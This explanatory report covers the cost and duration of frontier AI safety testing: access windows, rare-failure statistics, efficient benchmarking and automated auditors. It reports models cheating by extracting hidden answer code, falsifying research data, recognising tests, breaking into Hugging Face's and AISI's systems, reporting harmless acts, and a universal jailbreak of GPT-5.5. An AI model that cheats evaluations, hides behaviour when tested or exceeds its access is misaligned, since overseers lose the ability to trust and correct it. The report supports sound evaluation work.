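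Grading instructions also take work to write. For PaperBench, an expert needed several full days per paper, and OpenAI found it hard to train others to do it well. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the interviewer estimated that some recent benchmarks cost millions of dollars to build. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks there, agreed that costs rise as models improve, but thought the results would also be worth more. He guessed that AI tools had doubled the speed of building benchmarks. SecProbe's developers had AI agents write their security tasks for about $0.64 each, so the cost of writing tasks may fall where a computer can check the result.

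AI tools help less when testers need something that other people want to keep secret. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a test in which models find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that doing this responsibly would mean buying flaws on the exploit market. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws alone for 20 tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million.

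### Compared with the cost of training

Kapoor and colleagues spent a total of $40,000 to run each combination they tested once. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that eight repeats would raise the cost to about $320,000. They also estimate that training a frontier model costs $50 million to $100 million, so the repeated tests would cost 0.3% to 0.6% as much as the training.

That comparison overstates the relative cost of testing because it sets the cost of testing nine models against the cost of training one. The average per model would be about $36,000, or less than 0.1% of the training cost. The training figure is also out of date. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI data up to July 2026 to estimate that the largest training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

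A careful developer, though, would test more than one version of its model. Testing five checkpoints, each with three elicitation settings, would raise the cost from $36,000 to about $530,000, or 0.2% of a $300 million training run. Another $5 million for new tasks and human baselines would bring the total to nearly 2%, but the developer could reuse the tasks and baselines for later models.

Published prices only approximate what a developer pays. A developer tests its own model on its own chips, so its cost doesn't include the profit margin built into published prices. But it can't use those chips to train models or serve customers while the tests are running. If chips are scarce, the lost revenue may be close to the published price.

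The computing power needed for safety tests would hardly delay training by itself. If a developer paused a 100-day training run and used all its chips for tests that needed 0.2% of the run's computing power, the tests would take about five hours, assuming the work could be spread perfectly across the chips. In practice, a 12-hour task still takes 12 hours however many chips the lab has, so a slow test can delay a lab even when it uses little computing power.

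Testing can take a much larger share when models are small or developers test them very often. The research group EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 small models in its Pythia family. Testing every checkpoint of such models can cost more than pretraining them. For agents, *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a few hundred dollars per evaluation pass adds up over the dozens of passes in a development cycle. Most of those passes help developers build a better model, so the total should not be counted as a cost of safety.

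### Why rare failures cost more to rule out

Showing that a model almost never does something harmful takes many more runs than showing that it has a dangerous ability, for which a single confirmed success may be enough. Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about ten failures a day for a model that carries out a million tasks a day.

Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

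(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The cost therefore rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 per run | Cost at $10 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $552 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,520 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $552,000 | $3 million |

The $10 column uses AISI's average for hacking tasks. The shorter MirrorCode example cost $251 per run. At that price, 300,000 runs would cost $75 million, roughly as much as some frontier training runs. Testers therefore can't rely on repeating very long tasks often enough to rule out rare failures, and need other evidence.

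The formula also applies only if no run fails. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7/p runs in total to reach the same conclusion. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 470,000 runs, or roughly $870,000 at the lower price.

Grading mistakes add more work. If an automatic grader raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 runs, 300,000 clean runs produce about 300 false alarms, which would take someone 75 hours to check at 15 minutes each. Faulty tasks cause similar problems, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives them as one reason METR doesn't estimate the length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time. That estimate would also require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design.

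More money can't fix every weakness in this method. The runs have to resemble real use, and testers learn little about the tasks they left out from making 3,000 attempts at each of 100 others. A model that can tell it's being tested may also behave well in all 300,000 attempts and then act differently after release.

### Frontier tests get dearer while old abilities get cheaper

In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, then a researcher at Epoch AI, explained that measuring the best current abilities is getting more expensive because reasoning models perform better when testers spend more on running them. He thought that doing this thoroughly might cost millions of dollars a year. Once a model has reached a given level of ability, however, the price of that level falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year.

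Later work supports both trends but finds a slower fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The paper compared the cost of whole tests rather than the price per token, so its figures account for the longer outputs of newer models.

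Suppose a frontier test costs $100 per run today. In a year, getting the same performance would cost $10 to $20, while a run on the new best model would cost $300 to $1,800. The second range is very uncertain because it is based on only a few record-setting models per test. On a well-known programming test, the average price across all models stayed about the same.

A developer's evaluation costs depend on what it is testing for. If a capability threshold stays fixed, the developer can reuse the same tasks, and newer models sometimes solve them with fewer tokens. Once models pass those tasks easily, the developer needs harder tasks, which cost more to run, to find out whether the models are close to the next threshold.

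Cheap tests also give poor early warning. An attacker may not be able to afford an ability that costs $1,000 per attempt, but the same ability may cost $100 to $200 a year later. A lab that tests only with small budgets could miss the ability until many people can afford it. Cottier argues for paying for expensive tests because the abilities they reveal will soon be widely available.

### Who runs out of money first

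Academics reach the limit of what they can afford long before the labs do. Testing six models on PaperBench with three repeats each would cost about $170,000. That's less than 0.1% of a $300 million training run, but few university groups can spend that much on one comparison. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had grown to 29,923 runs and 54 models by October 2026, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were still missing because agent tests are so expensive.

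Government institutes and specialist nonprofits can afford more, and AISI now uses very large budgets for its hardest tasks. Their staff can still run short of time. METR does about 1,000 runs to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. At AISI's average of $10 per run, these would cost about $10,000, but METR's staff also have to set up the model, restart failed runs and check for cheating. METR says its capacity is limited, and it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it last updated its results in May 2026.

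Money doesn't help if a developer restricts access. OpenAI's researchers couldn't finish their PaperBench experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic limited how fast they could use it. According to Axios, outside testers often share one connection to a new model before its release and quickly reach the usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that developers give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

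## How long testing before release takes

Even a well-funded outside tester can't start until the developer provides the model, and usually has to report back before the developer releases it. The time the tester has with the model before release is the access window. Among the windows whose lengths developers and evaluators have published, most since late 2025 lasted between three days and two weeks. These figures are the most direct public evidence of how much calendar time safety testing takes, but they measure only the time testers were given, which several testers have said wasn't enough.

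### Access windows since GPT-4

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected window lengths for models released up to April 2026. Most come from METR's reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards at release. miclchen did the research with an AI model and spot-checked the results. METR's own report on GPT-5 confirms that it got access four weeks before release. For later models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one window, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a case in which a regular tester got no window at all.

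The testers in the table include AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began about seven months before; length of access not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" |
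| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About two and a half months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, four weeks of access |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
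| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | AISI | None |

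The first two models in the table, both from OpenAI, had months of outside involvement, and no later model did. Testing time has shown no steady trend since then. METR's time with OpenAI's models more than tripled between o1-preview and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and none with Mythos 5.1, although it tested Mythos 5 in between. The testers were looking for different things, so a week of SecureBio's biology tests isn't comparable with a week of METR's software tasks.

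Testing doesn't always take up all the time between a tester receiving a model and the model's release. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Apollo received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch, but has indicated that it had less time than that for testing.

These are only the cases in which someone published the length of testing. Many other models had outside tests of undisclosed length. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the kinds of access it had but not how long it had them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two DeepSeek models that METR tested without the company's involvement. It also dates the GPT-4o report to almost three months after that model's release.

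Developers also have some control over what testers publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It's hard to tell whether selective reporting makes the testing windows in the table longer or shorter than is typical. Developers have a reason to advertise long windows, while testers have most reason to mention short ones, because a short window limits what they can conclude from the results.

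The table also leaves out developers' own testing, which is most of the work. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, according to its *System Card* (2026) for those models. OpenAI's own work on Astra took much longer than Apollo's three days. After first judging that Astra might have Critical cyber ability, OpenAI spent several weeks gathering more evidence and running more tests before concluding that it did.

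### Where the time goes

More computing power mainly shortens the time spent running tests, because testers can run separate tasks, or repeats of the same task, at the same time. In its three days with Astra, Apollo completed at least 30,000 runs of a single test, in which the model worked on a simulated research project and could falsify the data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

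Developers can also use computing power to avoid some of the wait for real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra attempt the last step of each in a simulated workspace. In a real trial, OpenAI would have had to wait for employees to come up with that many tasks. Astra produced about half as many serious warning flags in the simulation as its predecessor. The simulation wasn't a perfect substitute, because Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work.

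Testers can use extra computing power only if the developer lets them, and shared usage limits often restrict how much they can use. Apollo had fast access to Astra for two of its three days.

Long tasks are harder to speed up because each step depends on the one before. If testers find a mistake in their setup at the end of a 12-hour task, rerunning it takes another 12 hours. The 19-day run in Epoch AI's MirrorCode would have lasted longer than most of the testing windows in the table. Elicitation also takes several rounds, because testers have to see the results of one round before they know what to change in the next. Developers can shorten elicitation by sharing what they already know. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the software in which the model works.

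Models also change during testing. Apollo received a second checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the first. Microsoft's red team, with more than 70 experts, spent several weeks testing successive checkpoints of GPT-5, though this wasn't an independent test because Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI. Starting with an early checkpoint gives testers more time than waiting for the final version, but some of their results may not apply to the released model.

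Safeguards are especially hard to test early, because the developer changes them in response to what testers find. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting past its safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests, in six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI couldn't properly test whether the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. More red-teamers might have found the jailbreak sooner, but they would still have had to wait for the fix before testing it.

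Trials of whether a model helps novices can take even longer, particularly in a biology laboratory, where more computing power doesn't make cells grow faster. Companies can avoid waiting for these trials by assuming that the model has the dangerous capability. Based on written tests, OpenAI treated Astra as having High biological and chemical capability, and therefore kept the stronger safeguards. It noted that further laboratory trials might eventually change that classification.

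Testers can also do some of the slow work before a model exists. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model predicts mutations in an unpublished experiment that tracked evolving viruses for 30 days. The experiment was already finished, so the model only had to predict the mutations.

That preparation helps only if the old tests are still hard enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that METR ran what it called a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability. METR couldn't find a limit, and said it would have to develop more hard tasks to do so. In an interview for *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, called designing tests for advanced systems "astonishingly hard".

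After the test runs, people have to interpret the results. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. If METR counted cheating as failure, its usual method, the model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about 11 hours. If it counted cheating as success, the figure was over 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Repeating the same tasks wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

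Mistakes can go unnoticed at this stage too. In June 2026, Anthropic found that a bug had affected every past run of a test in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. The type of processor had varied between runs. When Anthropic repeated the test with the same type of processor each time, Claude Opus 4.7's result rose from a 35-fold speed-up to a 51-fold one. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's scores on health tests 19 days after releasing the model because it had configured the tests wrongly.

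Finally, testers write up their findings and the developer reviews them. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published.

Extra chips might be of limited help because they speed up only the test runs. Suppose an evaluation takes 14 days: two for setup, six for runs, three for reading the results and three for writing and review. With ten times as much computing power and no long tasks, the runs would take about 14 hours and the whole evaluation nearly nine days. Even if the runs were instantaneous, the other steps would still take eight days. To get much below that, the testers would need automated analysis, more staff or an earlier start.

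### Months to days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut some of its safety testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers of GPT-4 had up to six months. They found some dangerous abilities only two months into that testing (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*). By April 2025, staff and outside groups sometimes had less than a week. One tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). The Financial Times's sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

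The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports claims that OpenAI committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but ran them only on older, less capable models. These tests require custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts. A former employee also objected to OpenAI testing checkpoints and then continuing to develop them.

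OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required the kind of fine-tuning its critics wanted, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods.

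The table supports part of the story. Red-teamers had GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release, and no tester in the table had a later model for that long. But METR had at least 15 days with o3, the model at the centre of the report, which was twice as long as it had with GPT-4.5 two months earlier. Some of o3's other testers may well have had only days. The six months spent testing GPT-4 may also be an unusual starting point for comparison, since OpenAI then had much less experience of such testing and fewer tests it could reuse.

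In July 2026, some testers made similar complaints about frontier developers in general, telling Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Models were also becoming harder to test, because they cheated more and recognised tests more often. Chan, the former METR researcher, blamed the short testing windows on testers' dependence on developers' goodwill. That dependence also makes it hard for testers to ask for a later launch.

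### Faster testing or fixed release dates

OpenAI attributes the short windows to testing having become efficient, and this seems partly right. Apollo could not have done 30,000 runs in three days by hand, and testers can reuse tasks, grading instructions and expert baselines from one model to the next. Testers also make some important discoveries quickly, such as the jailbreak that AISI found in six hours.

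The other explanation is that developers choose a release date and testers do what they can before then. The Financial Times's sources described OpenAI's testing roughly this way. Anthropic said AISI and Apollo got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "fairly short notice".

Testers have often run out of time recently, which suggests that testing hasn't only become faster. METR seems to have had enough time with GPT-5, since it had preliminary results six days before the release. But Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5 more confidently. AISI didn't complete its agent evaluations of how easily monitors could catch Astra misbehaving, and said its analysis lacked depth partly because testing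 time was limited. It was still running follow-up experiments on another Astra result when OpenAI published the system card.

Testers nearly always want more time, so unfinished tests are better evidence that a testing window was too short than testers' wishes are. But time wasn't always the main obstacle. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Because of this awareness and the short window, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Another week would have helped only if Apollo had used it to build tests that Astra couldn't recognise. METR based its conclusion about Mythos 5 partly on information that Anthropic shared, which took very little testing time.

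Automated tests take less time than they used to, probably because testing has become more efficient. Fixed release dates are probably a better explanation for the shortest recent windows for outside testers. Too little is public about developers' own schedules to say which explanation fits their internal testing.

If release dates determine how long testing lasts, a three-day window isn't evidence that three days are enough, or that adequate testing would delay a developer so little. AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. If it had needed 20, the minimum that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations, and couldn't have started earlier, the release would have slipped by 17 working days, or more than three weeks. In a lab with a 17-week development cycle, a delay of that length would cut the pace of development by about a sixth if the next training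 run also had to wait, but would have no effect on it otherwise.

OpenAI has said that it began training a newer internal model on 28 August 2026, four days before it announced its conclusion about Astra's cyber ability and six days before it released Astra. Extra days of outside testing would therefore have delayed customers' access to Astra, but not necessarily the development of its successor.

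### Testing during development

Several evaluators now argue that even a longer testing period just before release would come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some risks depend on the company's own monitoring and controls, which outsiders can't examine by questioning a model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

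GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly proposes continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who already knew the company's systems could prepare during training, so a thorough assessment might add less time before release. But they would also be present for decisions about training and internal use, when a bad result could delay development as well as release.

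At OpenAI, internal use of a model already has to wait for testing. The company required Astra to pass new alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted use before making it widely available to its own staff as a coding agent.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would make such a wait compulsory. A developer would register each checkpoint of a significantly more capable model with an auditor, then use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those involving large groups of agents, long tasks or models with memory. A fixed minimum would also stop a developer from shortening the tests to meet a release date.

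Under this proposal, the developer could keep training the model during the wait, so even 90 days of testing wouldn't stop a training run. But its researchers would always work with models at least three months old. How much that slowed them would depend on how much their research relied on the newest model.

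## Experiments on cheaper and faster testing

Getting more information from each run helps testers who have only a few days with a model. Researchers have cut some question-and-answer tests by more than 99% with little loss of accuracy. They have made much smaller cuts to agent evaluations, and almost none to tests that require training a model.

### Why a few questions can stand for thousands

Many methods for shortening tests come from item response theory, which exam designers developed for people. Each question has a difficulty b, and each test-taker has an ability θ. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

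p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The tester learns the most from a question whose difficulty equals the model's ability, because the model's probability of passing, p, is then 50% and neither result is expected. If the model was almost certain to pass, the tester learns very little from seeing it pass. The information from one question is p(1 − p), and the ability estimate gets more precise as information from more questions adds up.

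This table shows how many questions it takes to match 40 questions that a model has an even chance of passing:

| Chance that the model passes | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 40 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 48 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 111 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 1,010 |

Testers have to use earlier models' results to estimate which questions will be of medium difficulty for a new model, so the method works best when the new model resembles the earlier ones.

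Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that much of the testing in Stanford's HELM benchmark was unnecessary for ranking models. Its core tests had 65,000 questions. With a tenth as many questions per test, the ranking of 37 models hardly changed, and with one four-hundredth as many, the models still fell into the same small groups. The team's Flash-HELM procedure gives each new model a short test and runs a more thorough one only if the model seems to rank near the top. It used 100 to 200 times less computing power and produced nearly the same ranking.

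Perlitz and colleagues also found that testers can safely ask fewer questions on each subject, but that dropping whole subjects makes the ranking unreliable. Even with the full HELM, testers couldn't reliably identify the best model.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) estimated scores as well as rankings. They used earlier models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,000 questions, to group questions that required similar abilities, and kept 100 representative questions. Their method estimates a new model's ability from its answers to those 100, then predicts its chance of answering each of the other 13,900 correctly. The estimated scores were off by about 2 percentage points on average.

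### Tests that adapt to the model

An adaptive test chooses each question according to the model's earlier answers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS, a system that starts with a question of average difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after every answer. It picks the next question at random from the five most informative, and stops once the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ATLAS needed 41 of 5,600 questions. The average error in its ability estimates was 0.157 on a scale from roughly −3 to 3.

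ATLAS relies on results from more than 3,000 models. Metabench, another shortened test, used more than 5,000 sets of results, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026). A new test for a dangerous ability does not have past results on this scale.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software, written by Pilditch at AISI, that keeps every question available but stops repeating it once the results are precise enough. In nine trials of about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, the software would have cut 57% to 97% of the attempts. Scores changed by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The savings were smaller on pass-or-fail tests than on tests with graded scores, because each pass-or-fail attempt provides less information. They would also be smaller in a test that started with fewer repeats.

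Adaptive testing can save money without saving time. A lab with enough chips could run 2,000 attempts at a 12-hour task simultaneously and finish in 12 hours. If it instead ran them in batches and decided after each batch whether to stop, four batches would take 48 hours, even if they totaled only 1,000 attempts. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful to testers who are short of computing power or have to share a rate-limited connection to the model.

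### Smaller savings on agent tests

Agent tests are harder to shorten. They usually have dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and each task kept still takes many steps. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a small set of tasks that distinguishes agents well with one scaffold may not with another.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tested a rule of keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks, cutting their cost by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the factor at 2 to 3.5. For the six benchmarks with published prices, the typical cost of testing one agent fell from about $720 to $280, and the rankings stayed close to those from the full tests. The rule didn't work for a science programming benchmark where only four of 65 tasks were of medium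 difficulty.

Another approach is to simplify the environment in which the agent works. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that interacting with the environment takes up to 41% of testing time in existing agent benchmarks, and it replaces that environment with a lightweight scheduling puzzle. Eliminating all of the interaction time would make a test at most 1.7 times as fast. Performance on a scheduling puzzle also doesn't show whether a model could break into a network.

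Ghosh and colleagues found no general way to shorten tests that involve training a model. Testing one new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each and costs about $2,400. If researchers skip some runs, they don't learn how the design performs on those parts of the test.

Testers can cut costs by measuring less. A version of PaperBench called Code-Dev has the model write the code to replicate a paper but doesn't run it. This halves the cost of the attempts to about $4,000 and cuts grading from $66 per paper to $10. But the tester no longer learns whether the replication works, which matters a great deal in a test of whether a model can automate AI research.

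### Rankings and danger thresholds

Most of these methods are designed to rank models correctly. A correct ranking may be enough for a model that performs worse than an older one already judged safe. But a new frontier model may outperform every earlier model, in which case its rank doesn't show whether it has crossed a capability threshold.

Shortened tests are least accurate for models that are better than all earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using up to 50 questions per model. When the new models were similar to the old ones, even a simple method worked well. It chose questions at random and fitted a statistical model to earlier results, which reduced the average error by 37% compared with averaging the new model's scores on the chosen questions. When the new models were better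 than all the old ones, most methods did no better than the plain average, though one still helped modestly.

The rule for shortening agent tests removes the hardest tasks, which add mostly noise to a ranking if nearly every agent fails them. But in a test of hacking ability, a model's first success on one of these tasks might be the most important result. METR, by contrast, ran only its hardest tasks on Mythos 5.

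*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* advises against using the rule for claims about absolute ability. With unfamiliar scaffolds, the shortened tests still ranked agents well but predicted their scores much less accurately. The paper also argues that absolute scores are misleading because many benchmarks contain faulty tasks or grading errors. That is a good reason to prefer rankings to scores on a public leaderboard. But a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards has to judge its absolute ability, so in that case faulty tasks are a reason to fix the test.

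Cheap tests can still help a developer decide where to spend more. Suppose the developer treats a 50% success rate on a set of questions as a warning sign. With 100 questions chosen at random, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. A model that scores 30% is clearly below the threshold, while one that scores 45% needs more testing. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,500 questions, which makes sense only for models near the threshold.

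If a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, Pilditch's software requires a result five times as precise before it stops testing. Pilditch checked this safeguard separately, because even the weakest model in the nine main trials succeeded too often to trigger it, at about 5% of the time. Savings may therefore be much smaller than on ordinary tests when a tester is looking for an ability that a model has only just begun to show.

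### Models that audit other models

Shorter tests save computing power, but people still have to invent the scenarios and read the transcripts. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, automates much of this work. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to test whether a model will lie to cover up a mistake. An auditor model then invents a situation, plays the user and simulates the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception and other behaviour.

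In the first published trial of Petri, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions. Running each combination once would produce 1,554 conversations and cost about $2,900 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run. The real cost could be quite different because each conversation also involves an auditor and a judge, but it would probably still be small compared with paying people to write and read that many conversations.

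The trial also showed why people still need to read some of the transcripts. Some models tried to report a company for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were responding more to cues in the story than to actual harm. An automated count of whistleblowing would not show this difference.

Bloom, a tool Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios, runs them and scores the results. It can write new scenarios each time, so a model can't have memorised the test. Anthropic said it developed tests of four behaviours and ran them on 16 models in only a few days.

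To check the scoring, Anthropic had people rate 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean the same order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.75. Bloom also distinguished, in nine of ten cases, ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately given an odd behaviour. These results are good for a screening tool, but a judge can put transcripts in nearly the right order and still be too strict or too lenient, which would matter for a standard that sets a maximum failure rate.

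Automated judges need testing too. When AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating in its evaluations, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had found. It still treats the monitor's count of cheating as a lower bound. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a hacking task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Cheaper judging lets testers check every transcript, but people still have to investigate the surprising ones.

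### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

Ruling out a rare failure by repeating a test can take hundreds of thousands of runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from a much smaller sample. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce the bad behaviour, even if the model never showed it during the test. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rose as the number of prompts grew.

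In a simplified example with invented numbers, a tester tries 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-100,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest risk among them about tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts would cause a failure about 1% of the time. The tester would almost certainly have seen no failures in the original 1,000 answers.

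The tester can calculate such small probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a specific harmful answer gives the probability of that answer. If many different answers would count as harmful, the tester may have to sample the model's answers repeatedly instead.

The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. A developer could use such a forecast to fix a problem before release instead of discovering it after millions of people have started using the model.

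The forecast depends on the test prompts resembling those the model will receive later. An attacker who searches for the worst possible prompt, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, can break that assumption. The method is also harder to use for agents, because a long task can go wrong in so many ways that no single answer captures the risk.

### Sharing results and testing during training

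Several organisations often pay to run the same test on the same model. Ghosh and colleagues describe a lab, a university group, an auditor and a journalist each running part of the same evaluation. They promote Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection of results created by the EvalEval research coalition. Its software converts logs from common testing tools, such as AISI's Inspect.

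Ghosh and colleagues argue that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all the compression methods combined. This seems too strong for agent tests, where using every result twice would halve costs, but keeping only tasks of medium difficulty already saves about as much or more. Sharing results has the advantage that it also works for tests that train a model. It also makes compression possible, because testers need detailed results from earlier models to know which tasks are informative.

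Shared logs would help less with the delay before a frontier release, because a new model has no earlier results to reuse and may differ more than other models from those in the collection. Organisations also have good reasons not to publish tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Reusing human baselines and older models' results could still leave testers more time for the new model.

Developers can also reduce the delay before release by starting tests during training, as Apollo and other evaluators have urged. In August 2026, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

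Cheap tests are especially useful when testing is frequent. Li and colleagues describe Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive method that other researchers designed for use during pretraining. It gives every checkpoint the same number of questions but chooses them according to the model's current ability. A question that is too hard early in training may become informative later.

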